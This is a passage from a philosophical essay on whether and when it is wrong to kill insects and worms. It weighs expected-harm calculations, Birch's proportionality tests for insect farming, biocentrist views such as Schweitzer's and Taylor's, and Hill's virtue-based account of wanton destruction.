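All of these views except Carruthers's give us a reason, for the fly's sake, to crush a fly instantly rather than poison it slowly. But they can disagree when the quicker method kills more flies. Suppose the invented numbers above are right, and someone must either poison one fly slowly or crush two instantly. On the simple deprivation account, poisoning one fly does 1.05 units of harm and crushing two does 2, so poisoning is better. On McMahan's account, poisoning one does 0.06 units of harm and crushing two does 0.02, so crushing is better.

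## When destruction is gratuitous

Someone choosing between poisoning one fly and crushing two presumably has a reason to get rid of flies, but someone who crushes an ant for fun has hardly any reason to do it. Even people who think ants matter very little tend to think this is wrong. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when a reason is too weak to justify hurting or killing a small animal.

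### Three tests

Lockwood defends a minimum ethic for insects, which he stated in *The Moral Standing of Insects and the Ethics of Extinction*: we should avoid actions that "may be reasonably expected to kill or cause nontrivial pain in insects" if we would give up nothing, or only something trivial, by avoiding them. This covers killing as well as pain, so it protects an ant that would die instantly. It excuses someone who steps on an unseen ant while fetching the post, because he had no particular reason to expect an ant there. Since the rule depends on what we would lose, people can apply it without agreeing on how much an insect matters.

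Mary Anne Warren set out seven principles in her 1997 book on moral status. According to *Respect for Life Principle* (2008), one of them is that we should not kill or harm any living thing without good reason. Under another, the Anti-Cruelty Principle, we need stronger reasons if the being can feel. Lovering explains in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status* (2004) that, for Warren, our obligations to a being grow with its morally relevant properties until it reaches full status, so we owe more to a person than to a mouse. Her principles cover far more than Lockwood's ethic does because they apply to all living things, including weeds. But Warren admits that the respect for life principle doesn't specify which reasons are good enough.

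Birch proposes a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering. He defines suffering as gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if people take fewer precautions than is proportionate. Torturing an animal for fun is indefensible on any reasonable ethical view, so the only proportionate response is to stop. Farming and animal research are different because there are strong reasons for them on at least one reasonable view, but people who do them must take enough care to limit the suffering.

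Birch considered a stricter rule, that we should minimise suffering as far as reasonably possible. He rejected it because giving up driving or living like a Jain is always reasonably possible, and there is no consensus that everyone must do so. He wants a minimum standard that people with very different values can accept. Kantians can see this standard as a duty to themselves, and followers of Indian religions can base it on non-violence.

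Birch's principle also covers carelessness. Someone who hurts a sentience candidate, such as an adult ant, without considering whether it might suffer is negligent, and someone who knows about the risk and ignores it is reckless. But because the principle concerns only suffering, it gives no reason to object if an ant dies instantly and painlessly, while Lockwood's does.

### When restraint costs nothing

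Each test can condemn crushing an ant for fun without first settling how much an ant matters. A short calculation explains why.

Let *p* be the probability that an animal is sentient, *w* its moral weight if it is, *h* the harm on the animal's own scale, and *c* the cost to us of refraining. If the animal can feel, the harm in human terms is *w* × *h*, and if it can't, the harm is zero. The expected harm is therefore

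*p* × (*w* × *h*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *w* × *h*.

On a simple expected-harm view, we should refrain when

*p* × *w* × *h* > *c*.

If *c* is zero, any positive values of *p*, *w* and *h* are enough. A weight of one millionth gives the same answer as a weight of 1. We can also rearrange the inequality to find how much the animal has to matter before we should spare it:

*w* > *c* / (*p* × *h*).

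The required weight shrinks to zero as what we lose by refraining does. So *w* affects what we should do only when we lose something by refraining, however we set it and whether or not we adjust it for an animal's status.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that ants can feel and that, if they can, a badly crushed ant would spend 100 seconds in severe pain. We can also measure the inconvenience of sparing the ant in seconds, by how many seconds of severe human pain would be equally bad. Stepping over an ant in plain view is no inconvenience, walking around it through a muddy flowerbed is as bad as 1 second of that pain, and missing a bus is as bad as 10.

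| Weight of an ant (*w*) | Expected harm (*p* × *w* × *h*) | Step over it (*c* = 0) | Walk through mud (*c* = 1) | Miss a bus (*c* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | Spare it | Spare it | Spare it |
| 0.1 | 3 seconds | Spare it | Spare it | Need not |
| 0.001 | 0.03 seconds | Spare it | Need not | Need not |
| 0.000001 | 0.00003 seconds | Spare it | Need not | Need not |

People whose estimates of an ant's moral weight differ by a factor of a million disagree about whether someone should step in mud or miss a bus to spare it, but they all agree that someone who can simply step over the ant should do so.

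This depends on *h* being positive. Story argues in his Prindle Institute article that a swift death is no loss to an insect. If he is right and the crushing is instant, *h* is zero and the inequality gives no reason to refrain. If the ant's remaining life would be miserable, *h* could be negative. But people who stamp on ants for fun don't usually make sure that the ant dies at once, and they don't know what its life would have been like. A small risk of a slow death makes the expected harm positive, unless ants' lives are on average bad enough for death to be a relief.

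### Whether a whim can justify harm

A more serious difficulty is that fun has some value, so if sparing the ant means giving up enjoyment, *c* isn't zero. With the invented numbers and a weight of 0.001, crushing the ant would be permissible if the fun was worth more than three hundredths of a second of pain.

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks about an even slighter reason. Suppose you feel like snapping your fingers to some music, but you know that by a strange causal connection this would kill 10,000 contented cows that nobody owns. Hardly anyone would call this perfectly all right, even if the cows died instantly and painlessly. As with the wild bird beaten in secret, the objection can't be about property, and since the cows are contented, death would not be a mercy.

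Some people would agree with Kant that the snap is wrong only because it would make you more callous towards other people. Nozick accepts that this is an empirical question, but he finds the supposed effect puzzling. If it were fine to do anything to animals, then harming them shouldn't make someone more dangerous to people, as long as they kept the difference between animals and people clearly in mind. Enjoying hitting a baseball doesn't make people much more likely to hit someone's head.

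The example is convincing when the harm is great and the animals clearly count for something, but it doesn't settle the case of one ant. If the snap slowly killed 10,000 ants with a weight of 0.001 each, the expected harm would be 10,000 × 0.03 = 300 seconds, or five minutes, of severe pain, far more than a snap of the fingers is worth. For a single ant, the expected harm would be only 0.03 seconds, and satisfying the whim might outweigh it.

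In a more helpful example from Nozick, you enjoy swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in front of the only place to do it, and your swing would smash its skull. You get no pleasure from hurting the cow. You could touch your toes instead, though that would be less fun. Only the *extra* pleasure of swinging, compared with the best exercise that harms no animal, counts in its favour. Nozick makes the same comparison for meat and concludes that the extra benefits Americans get from eating it don't justify killing the animals.

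The person on the garden path could stamp on dry leaves instead. If that would be just as much fun, the person loses nothing by sparing the ant. If leaves are no substitute because the fun is in making a living thing suffer, the person must believe that the ant suffers, and so can't use the excuse that ants probably feel nothing.

A sadist's pleasure might still be greater than the ant's expected pain. According to *Human beings and the other animals*, people have traditionally accepted nearly any reason for hurting or killing animals except malicious enjoyment. Birch also calls sadism an unreasonable position, and thinks a liberal society can ban acts that depend on it.

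Excluding this kind of pleasure makes sense, but the inequality doesn't do so by itself, so we have to add a rule about which benefits may count towards *c*. Even then, animals with small weights will lose almost every conflict with people who have some innocent use for them. Nozick makes a similar complaint about a rule that lets people sacrifice animals whenever the total benefit is greater than the loss. He thinks this rule would make animals too subordinate to us if people always gained more from the sacrifice than the animals lost.

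### Attention and small costs

To notice ants, the person fetching the post would have to study the ground at every step, and most of the time there would be none to save. If looking carefully had a one in fifty chance of saving an ant with a weight of 0.001, the expected benefit would be 0.03 / 50 = 0.0006 seconds of pain avoided. Even a little attention is probably worth more than that.

This excuses people who don't see the ant, but not someone who sees it and goes out of their way to step on it. Deliberating also takes time, and anyone who stopped to estimate probabilities would lose more than the ant could gain. But a habit of leaving insects alone unless there is a reason not to takes hardly any thought.

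Trivial inconveniences can also add up. If sparing an insect takes ten seconds and someone has the chance to do it a hundred times a day, sparing them all takes nearly 17 minutes a day, or about 100 hours a year. Reducing Suffering's *The Importance of Insect Suffering* recommends that people generally avoid silk and shellac, drive less, especially on wet roads, and walk less on grass and in the woods. Each change would be small for many people, but someone who made all of them would live quite differently.

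This is a bigger problem for Lockwood's ethic than for the expected-harm view. His ethic depends on the burden of avoiding a particular action, and a hundred trivial burdens may together be a serious one. On the expected-harm view, a hundred occasions multiply both sides of the inequality by a hundred, so the answer stays the same. It changes only if the burden grows faster than the number of occasions, as it might once caring for insects leaves no time for sleep or friends. Lockwood could ask whether a whole habit is more than a trivial burden, but he would then have to say how to divide a life into habits. On either view, sparing a hundred ants is no burden if sparing each one is no burden.

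### When feeling is very unlikely

If *p* is zero, the inequality never gives us a reason to refrain, however little we would lose by refraining. The evidence about insects makes it hard to be certain that *p* is zero for an ant. *Do Insects Matter?* (Crummett, 2021) therefore gives insects the benefit of the doubt when we can do so without sacrificing anything too important.

If any positive probability of feeling is enough, it would also be wrong to tear up a fern for no reason, since hardly anyone can conclusively rule out that a fern has feelings. This is less odd than it sounds, because a minute probability gives only a minute reason to spare the fern, and almost any reason to tear it up would outweigh that.

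Birch still thinks that being unable to rule out feeling is too low a standard for policy, because everything would meet it. The duty he proposes, to consider precautions, therefore applies to sentience candidates such as adult ants but not, for now, to nematodes. He calls this duty a minimum, so people can choose to be careful with worms too.

Warren's respect for life principle doesn't depend on *p*, since the worm only has to be alive for it to apply. Someone who is sure that worms feel nothing could also object to the cruelty of a person who destroys them for fun.

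### Driving and pest control

Drivers knowingly kill insects as a side effect of driving. Birch treats driving as an activity that people may continue, so his principle requires only proportionate precautions, and there may be none for insects. Similarly, he says that if evidence showed dust mites were sentience candidates, we might still decide that nothing we could do to help them would be proportionate.

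On Lockwood's ethic, the answer depends on the journey. A nurse who lives far from the hospital would lose a lot by not driving to work, but someone going to a shop around the corner could perhaps walk with little inconvenience. If a journey killed 50 insects, each with a weight of 0.001 and each dying as slowly as the ant in the table died, the expected harm would be 1.5 seconds of severe pain. It would probably be less, since windscreens tend to kill quickly. That harm could be a reason to choose one of two equally convenient ways of travelling, but not to cancel a visit to a friend.

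Mosquito control is easier to justify when mosquitoes spread malaria, because sparing them leads to human illness and death. Crummett intentionally killed insects when he treated his cats for fleas. Nuisance is a weaker reason. Buglife's *To Kill or Not to Kill That is the Question 3* calls it "particularly questionable", although the charity acknowledges that midges in the Scottish Highlands can affect the economy. Burkett's article for the Prindle Institute argues that hurting a lanternfly for no good reason is wrong, but that we also have to consider what an invasive species does to other living things.

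A good reason to kill insects doesn't justify every way of killing them. Suppose two insecticides are equally cheap, safe and effective against mosquitoes, but one kills in seconds and the other takes hours. The slower one has no advantage, so the extra hours of possible pain are gratuitous even if killing the mosquitoes is fully justified.

Nobody knows which insecticide is more humane, and Birch says decisions about pesticides never take insect welfare into account. He cites an estimate that around 100 trillion insects are on insecticide-treated land in the United States at any one time. With so many insects, some research into which insecticides are more humane would be worth funding even if each insect had very little moral weight.

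### Killing more than the research needs

Governments use small invertebrates to check the health of rivers. In the method Poland uses to meet European Union rules, staff collect animals from the riverbed and preserve the whole sample, which kills everything in it. They then identify the animals in a randomly chosen part of the sample. The analysis needs at least 350 animals.

Koperski (2023), in *It Is Not Only Data*, estimates that monitoring killed at least 12.7 million invertebrates in Poland's rivers and streams between 2012 and 2019. He reports that the sampling killed an average of 12 times as many animals as the analysis needed, and that 80.4 percent of the dead animals went unused. A very rough estimate for Europe is 18 million killed a year.

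Monitoring rivers is defensible, and it may also benefit the animals that live in them. But that doesn't justify the surplus deaths unless they would be hard to avoid. They might be, because researchers collect large samples partly for fear of ending up with too little data. However, the average number killed differed between laboratories by a factor of up to 35, and the laboratory explained more of the variation than the type of river did. Koperski attributes this to how much empathy the staff have for invertebrates. His figures don't measure empathy, and differences in training or technique might explain the gap equally well. But if the laboratories that kill fewer animals get equally good results, the others could probably kill fewer without much difficulty.

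Some changes look easy to make. Staff can return crayfish and large mussels to the water when they recognise them on the spot. Researchers are also developing ways to identify species from DNA that animals leave in the water, which could make killing them unnecessary.

Drinkwater, Robinson and Hart, in *Keeping invertebrate research ethical in a landscape of shifting public opinion*, don't object to killing invertebrates for research, but they want scientists to choose their methods more carefully and learn from the principles of replacement, reduction and refinement that already guide vertebrate research. Faunalytics' *Entomology And The Ethical Treatment Of Insects* describes a version for insects, under which researchers should use simulations or existing collections if they can, kill fewer insects if they can't, and improve how they kill them.

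In 2017, the Great Wasp Survey asked people in Britain to trap wasps and send them to scientists. Critics attacked it for killing pollinators. Drinkwater and colleagues reply that the traps caught no queens and few other animals, and that two weeks of trapping produced data comparable to four decades of sampling by experts. Their reply is a good answer to the charge that the deaths were pointless or harmed wasp populations, but it doesn't address how much the trapped wasps may have suffered, or whether another trap would have killed them faster.

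### Judging a rule for insect farms

Crummett warns that people may soon farm tens of trillions of insects a year, so even small harms to each could add up to something very bad. Applying Lockwood's ethic means considering what a particular customer would give up. Someone who likes lentils just as much as crickets, and can buy them for the same price, loses nothing by choosing the lentils. Birch allows farming to continue with precautions, partly because insects might become a sustainable source of protein.

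Farms kill insects by methods that include boiling, freezing, drying, crushing and shredding. In 2023 one company described its steaming process as humane without citing evidence. Birch wants any company starting an insect farm to need a licence. That company would have to pay for a code of good practice, but the licensing body would choose the independent experts who write it.

Birch suggests that a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens use four tests to decide whether a precaution is proportionate. Experts would tell the panel what each option is likely to achieve, and the citizens would make the value judgements. They would apply the tests to the proposed precaution, such as a rule that cricket farms must shred crickets instead of steaming them alive, rather than to cricket farming itself.

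The panel would first ask whether a precaution is *permissible in principle*. A precaution fails this test if it violates an absolute human right, such as the right not to be enslaved, or conflicts too deeply with people's shared values. A rule about slaughter equipment passes easily.

*Adequacy* requires the rule to reduce the risk of suffering to an acceptable level or, if nothing can do that, to reduce it as much as any permissible option would. Shredding destroys the brain quickly, and Birch thinks it may be the best method available given what we know. Experts can estimate how long a cricket takes to die in the shredder, but the citizens have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

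A measure passes the test of *reasonable necessity* only if it imposes no more burden than is needed for adequacy. If shredding is adequate, closing every cricket farm would be excessive. A ban might pass the test if no method were adequate. Birch supports a ban on octopus farming because he thinks no farm could give octopuses decent lives. He gives the EU's 2018 ban on three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies as an example of a limited measure. That ban left other pesticides on the market, and he doesn't say whether it went far enough.

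Finally, *consistency* means the panel should be able to reconcile the rule with how it treats other risks. Switzerland and New Zealand ban boiling live crabs or lobsters without stunning them first, so a panel there would need a good reason to allow farms to steam crickets alive. It would also have to consider whether the rule creates new risks, such as driving farms to countries with lower standards. The panel may depart from past practice if it can justify the change.

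Animal rights theorists have criticised principles of this kind for demanding too little, and Birch's is permissive. It treats an activity as defensible if one reasonable view supports it, even if most people find the other views more convincing. Birch accepts that his principle demands little, because a stricter one would lose the broad agreement he wants.

Even with the tests, the panel may also have to decide how much a cricket matters. It can require shredding without deciding this if shredding costs the same as steaming and works just as well for the farm. But if shredding doubles the price of the food, the panel has to weigh the crickets' possible pain against what people would pay to prevent it.

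## If nothing is felt, whether wanton destruction is still wrong

If crickets feel nothing, killing them causes no pain, but many people would still dislike the idea of someone killing them for no reason.

Suppose a woman finds a jar of ten thousand nematodes in a laboratory. Nobody owns them or has any use for them. On a whim, she kills them with bleach, and nobody else will ever find out. Suppose also that nematodes feel nothing and that she knows this. The expected harm is then zero, so the calculation that favored sparing the ant gives her no reason to spare the worms.

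Someone who thinks she still did something wrong can say that she wronged the worms, which must then have interests that don't depend on feeling, or that the act was wrong even though it wronged nobody. The number of worms, ten thousand, should matter on the first view but may hardly matter on the second.

### Schweitzer, Goodpaster and Taylor

In the 1920s the doctor and theologian Albert Schweitzer based his ethics on "reverence for life". He started from the fact that he was a living thing that wanted to live, surrounded by others that wanted the same. He concluded that it is good to preserve and promote life and bad to destroy or damage it, and he refused to rank some lives above others. A person who follows this ethic and sees an earthworm stranded on the road after rain will move it to the grass.

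Schweitzer knew that people can't avoid killing. A farmer who mows a thousand flowers to feed his cows does only what he needs to do. But if he idly knocks the head off one flower on his way home, he does wrong, because nothing forced him to. Nothing forced the woman to use the bleach either, so Schweitzer would condemn her.

His reasoning depends on the worm wanting to live, as he does. If the worm feels nothing, it's unclear whether it wants anything, except in the loose sense in which water "wants" to run downhill.

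The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster avoided this problem in a 1978 essay on what it takes to deserve moral consideration. Attfield (2008) suggests in *The Ethics of the Environment* that Goodpaster revived a version of Schweitzer's view without the belief that all living things feel. Goodpaster argued that if morality is largely about doing good and avoiding harm, it should take into account anything we can benefit or harm. We can benefit a tree by watering it and harm it by poisoning it, so trees deserve some consideration, and so do worms.

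Goodpaster also suggested that the capacity to feel evolved because it helps animals stay alive, so it would be strange to care about the feelings and not about the life they serve. This argument is weaker, since the reason something evolved doesn't settle what is valuable about it. Friendship may also have evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, but few people think it matters only for that reason.

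Goodpaster separates whether a thing deserves consideration from how much it deserves. He can therefore say that the woman had only a weak reason to spare the worms. That is enough to make killing them wrong, because she had almost no reason to do it.

Paul Taylor's book *Respect for Nature* (1986) gives a fuller account of what is good for an unfeeling thing. He calls every organism a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its activities are organised towards goals of its own. A worm keeps itself alive and continues its kind by finding food, repairing damage, moving away from dangerous heat and reproducing. We can take up its standpoint by asking whether an event helps or hinders these activities, even if the worm feels nothing. The lecture notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* give the example of a bulldozer crushing a tree's roots, which harms the tree without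 causing it pain.

Taylor thinks we should respect every organism if we accept four beliefs, which Abplanalp quotes from Taylor's book. They are that humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other living things, that all species depend on one another, that each organism pursues its own good in its own way, and that humans are not inherently superior.

To support the last belief, Taylor argues that people who rank mathematics above climbing trees are judging by what is good in a human life, and that climbing is more valuable in a monkey's life. This is a fair criticism of one argument for human superiority, but it doesn't show that a worm has any worth. Taylor's case depends mostly on the third belief, and someone could agree that a worm pursues its own good and still ask why anyone should care whether it succeeds.

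Taylor also holds that all organisms have *equal* inherent worth, which seems to imply that the woman has done something much worse than murdering one person. Gene Spitler objected that Taylor's outlook makes killing insects and wildflowers as bad as killing humans. In *In Defense of Biocentrism*, Taylor (1983) denied that the outlook was unreasonable. In his book, Taylor allows people to defend themselves and meet their basic needs at the expense of other organisms. Attfield finds these practical rules sensible but doesn't see how they fit with equal worth.

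None of Taylor's exceptions allows killing a living thing on a whim. Attfield's biocentrism is less extreme than Taylor's, because he gives equal weight only to equal interests. A worm's interests may be much smaller than a person's, even if some of the worm's interests don't depend on feeling.

### Whether anything is good for a worm that feels nothing

Sentientists reply that nothing matters to a worm that feels nothing, so nothing we do can make things worse for it. Biocentrists answer that what is good for someone can differ from what they want or notice. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it. Attfield says that even in sentient creatures, many interests, such as the interest in health, don't depend on sentience.

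But scurvy makes the sailor weak and miserable, and it may kill him, which would end all his experiences. To test whether health matters apart from experience, we need a case in which the person will never feel anything again. Suppose a patient is permanently and completely unconscious, and her kidneys begin to fail. Her family may be distressed, but it is doubtful that she is any worse off. A biocentrist can insist that she is, though many people would find this hard to believe.

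The philosopher John Basl thinks that the biocentrist can win this part of the argument. He attacks biocentrism in his 2019 book *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, but spends half of it trying to build the best possible version of the view. According to Dunnington's review of the book, Basl argues that welfare doesn't consist only of conscious states, or of a match between those states and the world. Aristotle would say that a woman without true friends is missing part of a good life, even if she believes she has them and never finds out otherwise.

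The example is good evidence that something can be bad for a person without feeling bad. It is weaker evidence about worms, because the woman has a mind and cares about friendship. Someone could accept that false friends are bad for her and still think a being with no mind has no welfare.

Attfield describes three imaginary planets that Donald Scherer used to try to draw out the biocentrist intuition. Lifeless has no organisms. Flora has organisms that live by photosynthesis and can repair and reproduce themselves, while those on Fauna can also move and perceive. Scherer expects most people to see nothing wrong in itself with destroying Lifeless, but to judge differently about destroying Flora, even though nothing there feels anything.

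Many people would probably object to destroying Flora. It doesn't follow that the plants would be victims, because people have similar intuitions about things that aren't alive. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see. One had the most beautiful mountains, rivers and stars, and the other was a heap of filth. Moore thought it better for the beautiful world to exist. If he was right, mountains can make a world better even if nobody sees them, but few people think we can wrong a mountain. We might want to preserve Flora for the same sort of reason.

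Moore later doubted his verdict. According to Lamb's *The Last Man* (2018), he came to hold that nothing is good in itself unless it involves some experience.

### Corkscrews and computers

Basl argues that even if poison is bad for a worm in some sense that doesn't involve feeling, this isn't enough to give the worm moral status. He asks what makes survival good for the worm, rather than just something that happens to it.

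His answer comes from evolution. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its purpose. Hearts exist today only because earlier hearts pumped blood, and they would still exist if those earlier hearts had been silent. Worms likewise exist because their ancestors survived and reproduced, so surviving and reproducing are a worm's ends. Bleach is bad for a worm because it frustrates those ends.

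But the same reasoning applies to a corkscrew. Corkscrews exist because people kept choosing designs that opened bottles, so opening bottles is a corkscrew's end, and rust is bad for it. If anything with a welfare has moral status, then snapping a corkscrew in half for fun wrongs the corkscrew.

Taylor tried to exclude machines from the things that have a good of their own by saying that their needs are really ours. When we say that a car needs oil, we mean that its owner needs it to have oil. Basl replies that it shouldn't matter whether nature or a designer selected a thing's traits. If it did, worms that God had designed for a purpose would have no good of their own. Laboratory worms raise a similar problem. If poison was bad for their wild ancestors, it surely doesn't stop being bad for worms that researchers have bred for a useful trait.

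A better answer is that a worm, unlike a corkscrew, builds and repairs its own body and makes more worms. Attfield thinks roughly this kind of difference between living creatures and artefacts is morally relevant. The difference is real, but a biocentrist who relies on it has changed the theory, because the worm's good now comes from self-maintenance and not from its evolutionary history. They would have to explain why self-maintenance deserves our help, and accept that a machine which repaired and copied itself would deserve help too.

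The evolutionary version also gives odd results for groups. Basl finds evidence that natural selection sometimes acts on groups of organisms, but rarely on species and never on ecosystems. Some apparently arbitrary groups would therefore have moral status, but a rainforest would not.

Dunnington mentions two more replies. A biocentrist could base moral status on something other than welfare, or a religious biocentrist could say that only things God selected for a purpose have a welfare. The second reply would exclude corkscrews, but it won't help a biocentrist who doesn't believe in God.

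Basl accepts that worms and corkscrews both have a welfare, but denies that having a welfare is enough for moral status. The link between welfare and moral status is intuitive, though. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen finds it plausible that any being whose life can go better or worse for it has moral standing. Anyone who agrees with Mogensen but is sure that corkscrews don't matter has to deny that corkscrews have a welfare. Sentientists can easily do this by denying that any unfeeling thing has one. On both Basl's view and the sentientist's, the woman with the bleach has not wronged the worms.

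### Kant on crystals and a worm

Perhaps we have duties concerning worms that we don't owe to the worms, as we may with paintings. Such duties might not depend on other people either. Lamb quotes the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, who allows that even the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that a tendency to destroy beautiful things in nature, such as plants and crystals, for no reason goes against a person's duty to himself. People can love a crystal without wanting to use it, and he thinks this love prepares them for morality, in which they must also value other people as more than useful objects. A habit of smashing crystals weakens that love. He thinks cruelty to animals is worse because it also dulls our sympathy with suffering.

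In his lectures, Kant told a story about the philosopher Leibniz, who examined a tiny worm and then carefully put it back on its leaf. Kant approved because he thought a humane person would be sorry to destroy such a creature for no reason.

If the worms feel nothing, the argument about sympathy doesn't seem to apply to the jar, but the argument about crystals still might. That depends partly on whether the woman could have found the worms beautiful. Nematodes are transparent and rather graceful under a microscope, though to the naked eye a jar of them looks more like cloudy water. Kant also objects to a tendency, and pouring out some bleach once may barely affect anyone's capacity for love. So he would probably disapprove of her, but only mildly.

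### Whether cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people

People often make a more practical version of Kant's argument, that hurting animals makes someone more likely to hurt humans. In *Is torturing an insect less immoral than torturing a non-human primate?* (Nahmias and Maitzen, 2014), Nahmias says that torturing an insect is a sign of bad character and may "harden" a person for worse acts. These claims are separate, because the cruelty could be a symptom of bad character without making it worse.

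Mather (2024), in *The Long Road from Religious and Ethical Traditions to Welfare of Invertebrates*, reports that people who abuse animals as children may go on to abuse other people as adults. In one of the best-known studies of the wider link between cruelty to animals and violence towards people, published in 1999, the sociologist Arnold Arluke and his colleagues compared the criminal records of 153 people prosecuted for cruelty by a Massachusetts animal protection charity with those of 153 neighbours of the same sex and similar age. Thirty-seven percent of the abusers had a record of violent crime, compared with 7 percent of the neighbours.

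This large difference doesn't support the claim about hardening, because cruelty to animals was no more likely to come before the other offences than after them. The abusers also had far more convictions for property crime, and it's hard to see how hurting a dog would harden someone for burglary. A simpler explanation is that some people break many kinds of rules. The study also covered only people who had been caught, and the animals they had hurt were mostly dogs and cats.

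There is a little evidence about much smaller animals. In 2007 a team led by Andy Martens asked people to drop live bugs into a machine that seemed to grind them up but left them unharmed. Some participants had to put in more bugs than others during a practice round. Among people who saw some similarity between themselves and bugs, those who had put in more during practice also put in more when they could go at their own pace. This seems to be a small hardening effect, but only towards bugs.

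Erin Buckels and colleagues used a similar machine in 2013. They had 71 people choose between several unpleasant jobs, including killing bugs, cleaning dirty toilets and putting a hand in ice water. People who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose killing bugs. This suggests that enjoying the killing can be a sign of a cruel personality. The animals were pill bugs, which are crustaceans, not insects. Neither experiment tested whether killing bugs makes anyone crueller to people.

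None of this gives much reason to condemn the woman. She believes, correctly, that the worms can't suffer, so she isn't practising indifference to suffering. As Nozick said about people who harm animals, harming one kind of creature shouldn't make someone more dangerous to another kind if they keep a clear moral difference between the two in mind.

Still, people don't always keep such differences in mind. *The Moral Importance of Invertebrates Such as Insects* (Knutsson, 2015) quotes Lockwood, who made his students anaesthetise insects partly because he thought students learn compassion through practice, as they learn dissection. Eisemann and his colleagues doubted that insects feel pain, but they also recommended anaesthetic, partly because it helps experimenters keep a respectful attitude towards living things. This is plausible for students who will handle animals for years, but much less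 relevant to a single evening with one jar.

### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing he can, animal or plant. This can't lead to cruelty towards other people, because there are none left. Routley thought it was obviously wrong, even if the killing was painless.

Lamb explains that Routley was attacking the principle that people may do what they wish as long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. Routley took this principle to be at the heart of Western ethics. If "others" means other people, the last man obeys it. We can't object that he is destroying things people need either, since nobody will be around to need them. So if he acts wrongly, the principle is false.

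Philosophers have often taken the last man example as proof that plants have value in themselves or even rights. Lamb thinks the original example supports neither conclusion directly. It refutes the freedom principle but does not establish what should replace it.

The example also combines several possible wrongs. The last man kills animals that can feel, so he may be taking good lives from them even if they die painlessly. He also ends every species he can reach, along with whatever might have evolved from them. The version Attfield describes, in which the dying man chops down a tree for no good reason, better isolates the question about unfeeling things. Many people still think he shouldn't do it, but that intuition is much weaker than the one about destroying all life.

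It is weaker still for a jar of common worms. Routley tentatively suggested forbidding acts that *would* harm other people if they were there, as well as acts that destroy a species. Neither rule covers the jar, because its loss would leave nobody worse off and there are vast numbers of other nematodes. Routley wasn't satisfied with these rules and considered dropping the freedom principle altogether. But someone who shares his verdict on the last man can consistently think that the woman did nothing wrong.

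### What sort of person would do it

In a 1983 essay, Thomas Hill described a rich man who bought a house with a beautiful garden and a huge old avocado tree, then cut everything down and covered the ground with asphalt. People who find this disturbing often struggle to say whose rights he violated or what harm he did. Hill suggested that they ask instead what sort of person would do this.

He pointed out that we sometimes criticise people for acts that aren't clearly wrong in themselves. In his example, a man pretends to love his grandmother because he wants her money, then secretly spits on her grave after she dies. Spitting on the grave doesn't hurt her, and nobody else knows about it, but it still reflects badly on his character.

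In Hill's view, people who destroy nature thoughtlessly tend to lack humility, gratitude and sensitivity. Someone with proper humility understands that the world wasn't made for them and that things can be worth noticing even when they have no use. The woman disregards ten thousand organisms because they don't matter to her. A technician who bleaches the same worms at the end of an experiment may not have this fault, so the criticism depends on why a person destroys them. A single odd impulse is also weak evidence of a person's character.

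This approach explains a common reaction without assuming that the victim matters. Writing in UnHerd (2021), Peter Franklin asks how you would feel if you found someone you love pulling the legs off a fly. He expects you would think less of an adult who did this, and concludes that an insect's life has at least some moral relevance. Hill could agree that we would react this way but reject Franklin's conclusion, because we might be judging the adult rather than valuing the fly.

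The views disagree less about whether to criticise the woman than about how seriously to take what she did:

| View | Did she wrong the worms? | How strong is the case against her? |
|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer | Yes | Strong, because she destroyed life without any need to |
| Goodpaster | Yes | Possibly very weak, since worms may count for little |
| Taylor | Yes, every one of them | Extremely strong if worms and people have equal worth |
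| Sentientism | No | None on the worms' behalf |
| Basl | No, though the bleach was bad for them | None on the worms' behalf |
| Kant | No | Weak for a single act, stronger for a habit |
| Routley | His example leaves this open | Unclear, because one jar is very different from all life |
| Hill | No | Depends on what the whim reveals about her |

Warren's respect for life principle belongs near Goodpaster's view, since it also covers every living thing.

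### Whether the vice presupposes a victim

The main objection to Hill is that he reverses the order of explanation. Tom Regan argued that an ideal of conduct that forbids vandalism makes no sense unless the things we are supposed to spare have some value of their own. Attfield agrees, and says that something about those things must make the humble and sensitive attitude a virtue.

Many people pop bubble wrap on a whim and enjoy it, and nobody thinks worse of them. If unfeeling worms matter no more than bubble wrap, destroying them for fun should be just as innocent. Calling the woman callous seems to require something for her to be callous about.

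The story of the grave doesn't fully answer this. The man's grandmother can no longer suffer, but she was a person and his contempt is for her, whereas unfeeling worms have never been anyone. Hill could say that the self-importance that blinds someone to worms also blinds them to other people. That may be true of many people, but it's an empirical claim, and someone could be careless with worms and still treat children very well.

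A better reply accepts that the worms must have some value but denies that they must have moral status. A man who burns a great painting for fun is a vandal, even though he can't wrong the painting. Regan's objection requires only that the destroyed thing has value of its own, and a painting may have that. A living worm is far more intricate than any painting and comes from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. It seems reasonable to admire this whether or not the worm feels anything, and a person who destroys a worm on a whim fails to appreciate something worth appreciating, while a person who pops bubble wrap destroys nothing comparable.

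On this reply, character no longer explains everything. The fault lies in responding badly to something valuable, so Hill would have to accept a kind of value in nature that he hoped to do without. The fault is also small, because common nematodes are abundant and very similar to one another, and destroying a jar of them is a much smaller loss than destroying a great painting. That seems about right for what the woman did, which is a little ugly but hardly wicked.

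The case against her would be much stronger if she didn't know that worms feel nothing, and nobody knows this. Knutsson argues that a decent person pays attention to small invertebrates and is cautious with them because they may be able to suffer. He thinks this trait can be defended from several starting points, including Aristotle's ethics, Hume's, and the view that virtues are the traits with the best results. He also quotes the philosopher Bernard Rollin, who accepts swatting flies for good reasons but would argue that it is never right to crush even an insect without a reason we could defend.

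If we are really uncertain whether worms matter, the objection to Hill is much weaker, because the vice requires only that they might matter and that the person doesn't care. Someone who fires a gun into a tent for fun, without checking whether anyone is inside, is callous even if the tent is empty.

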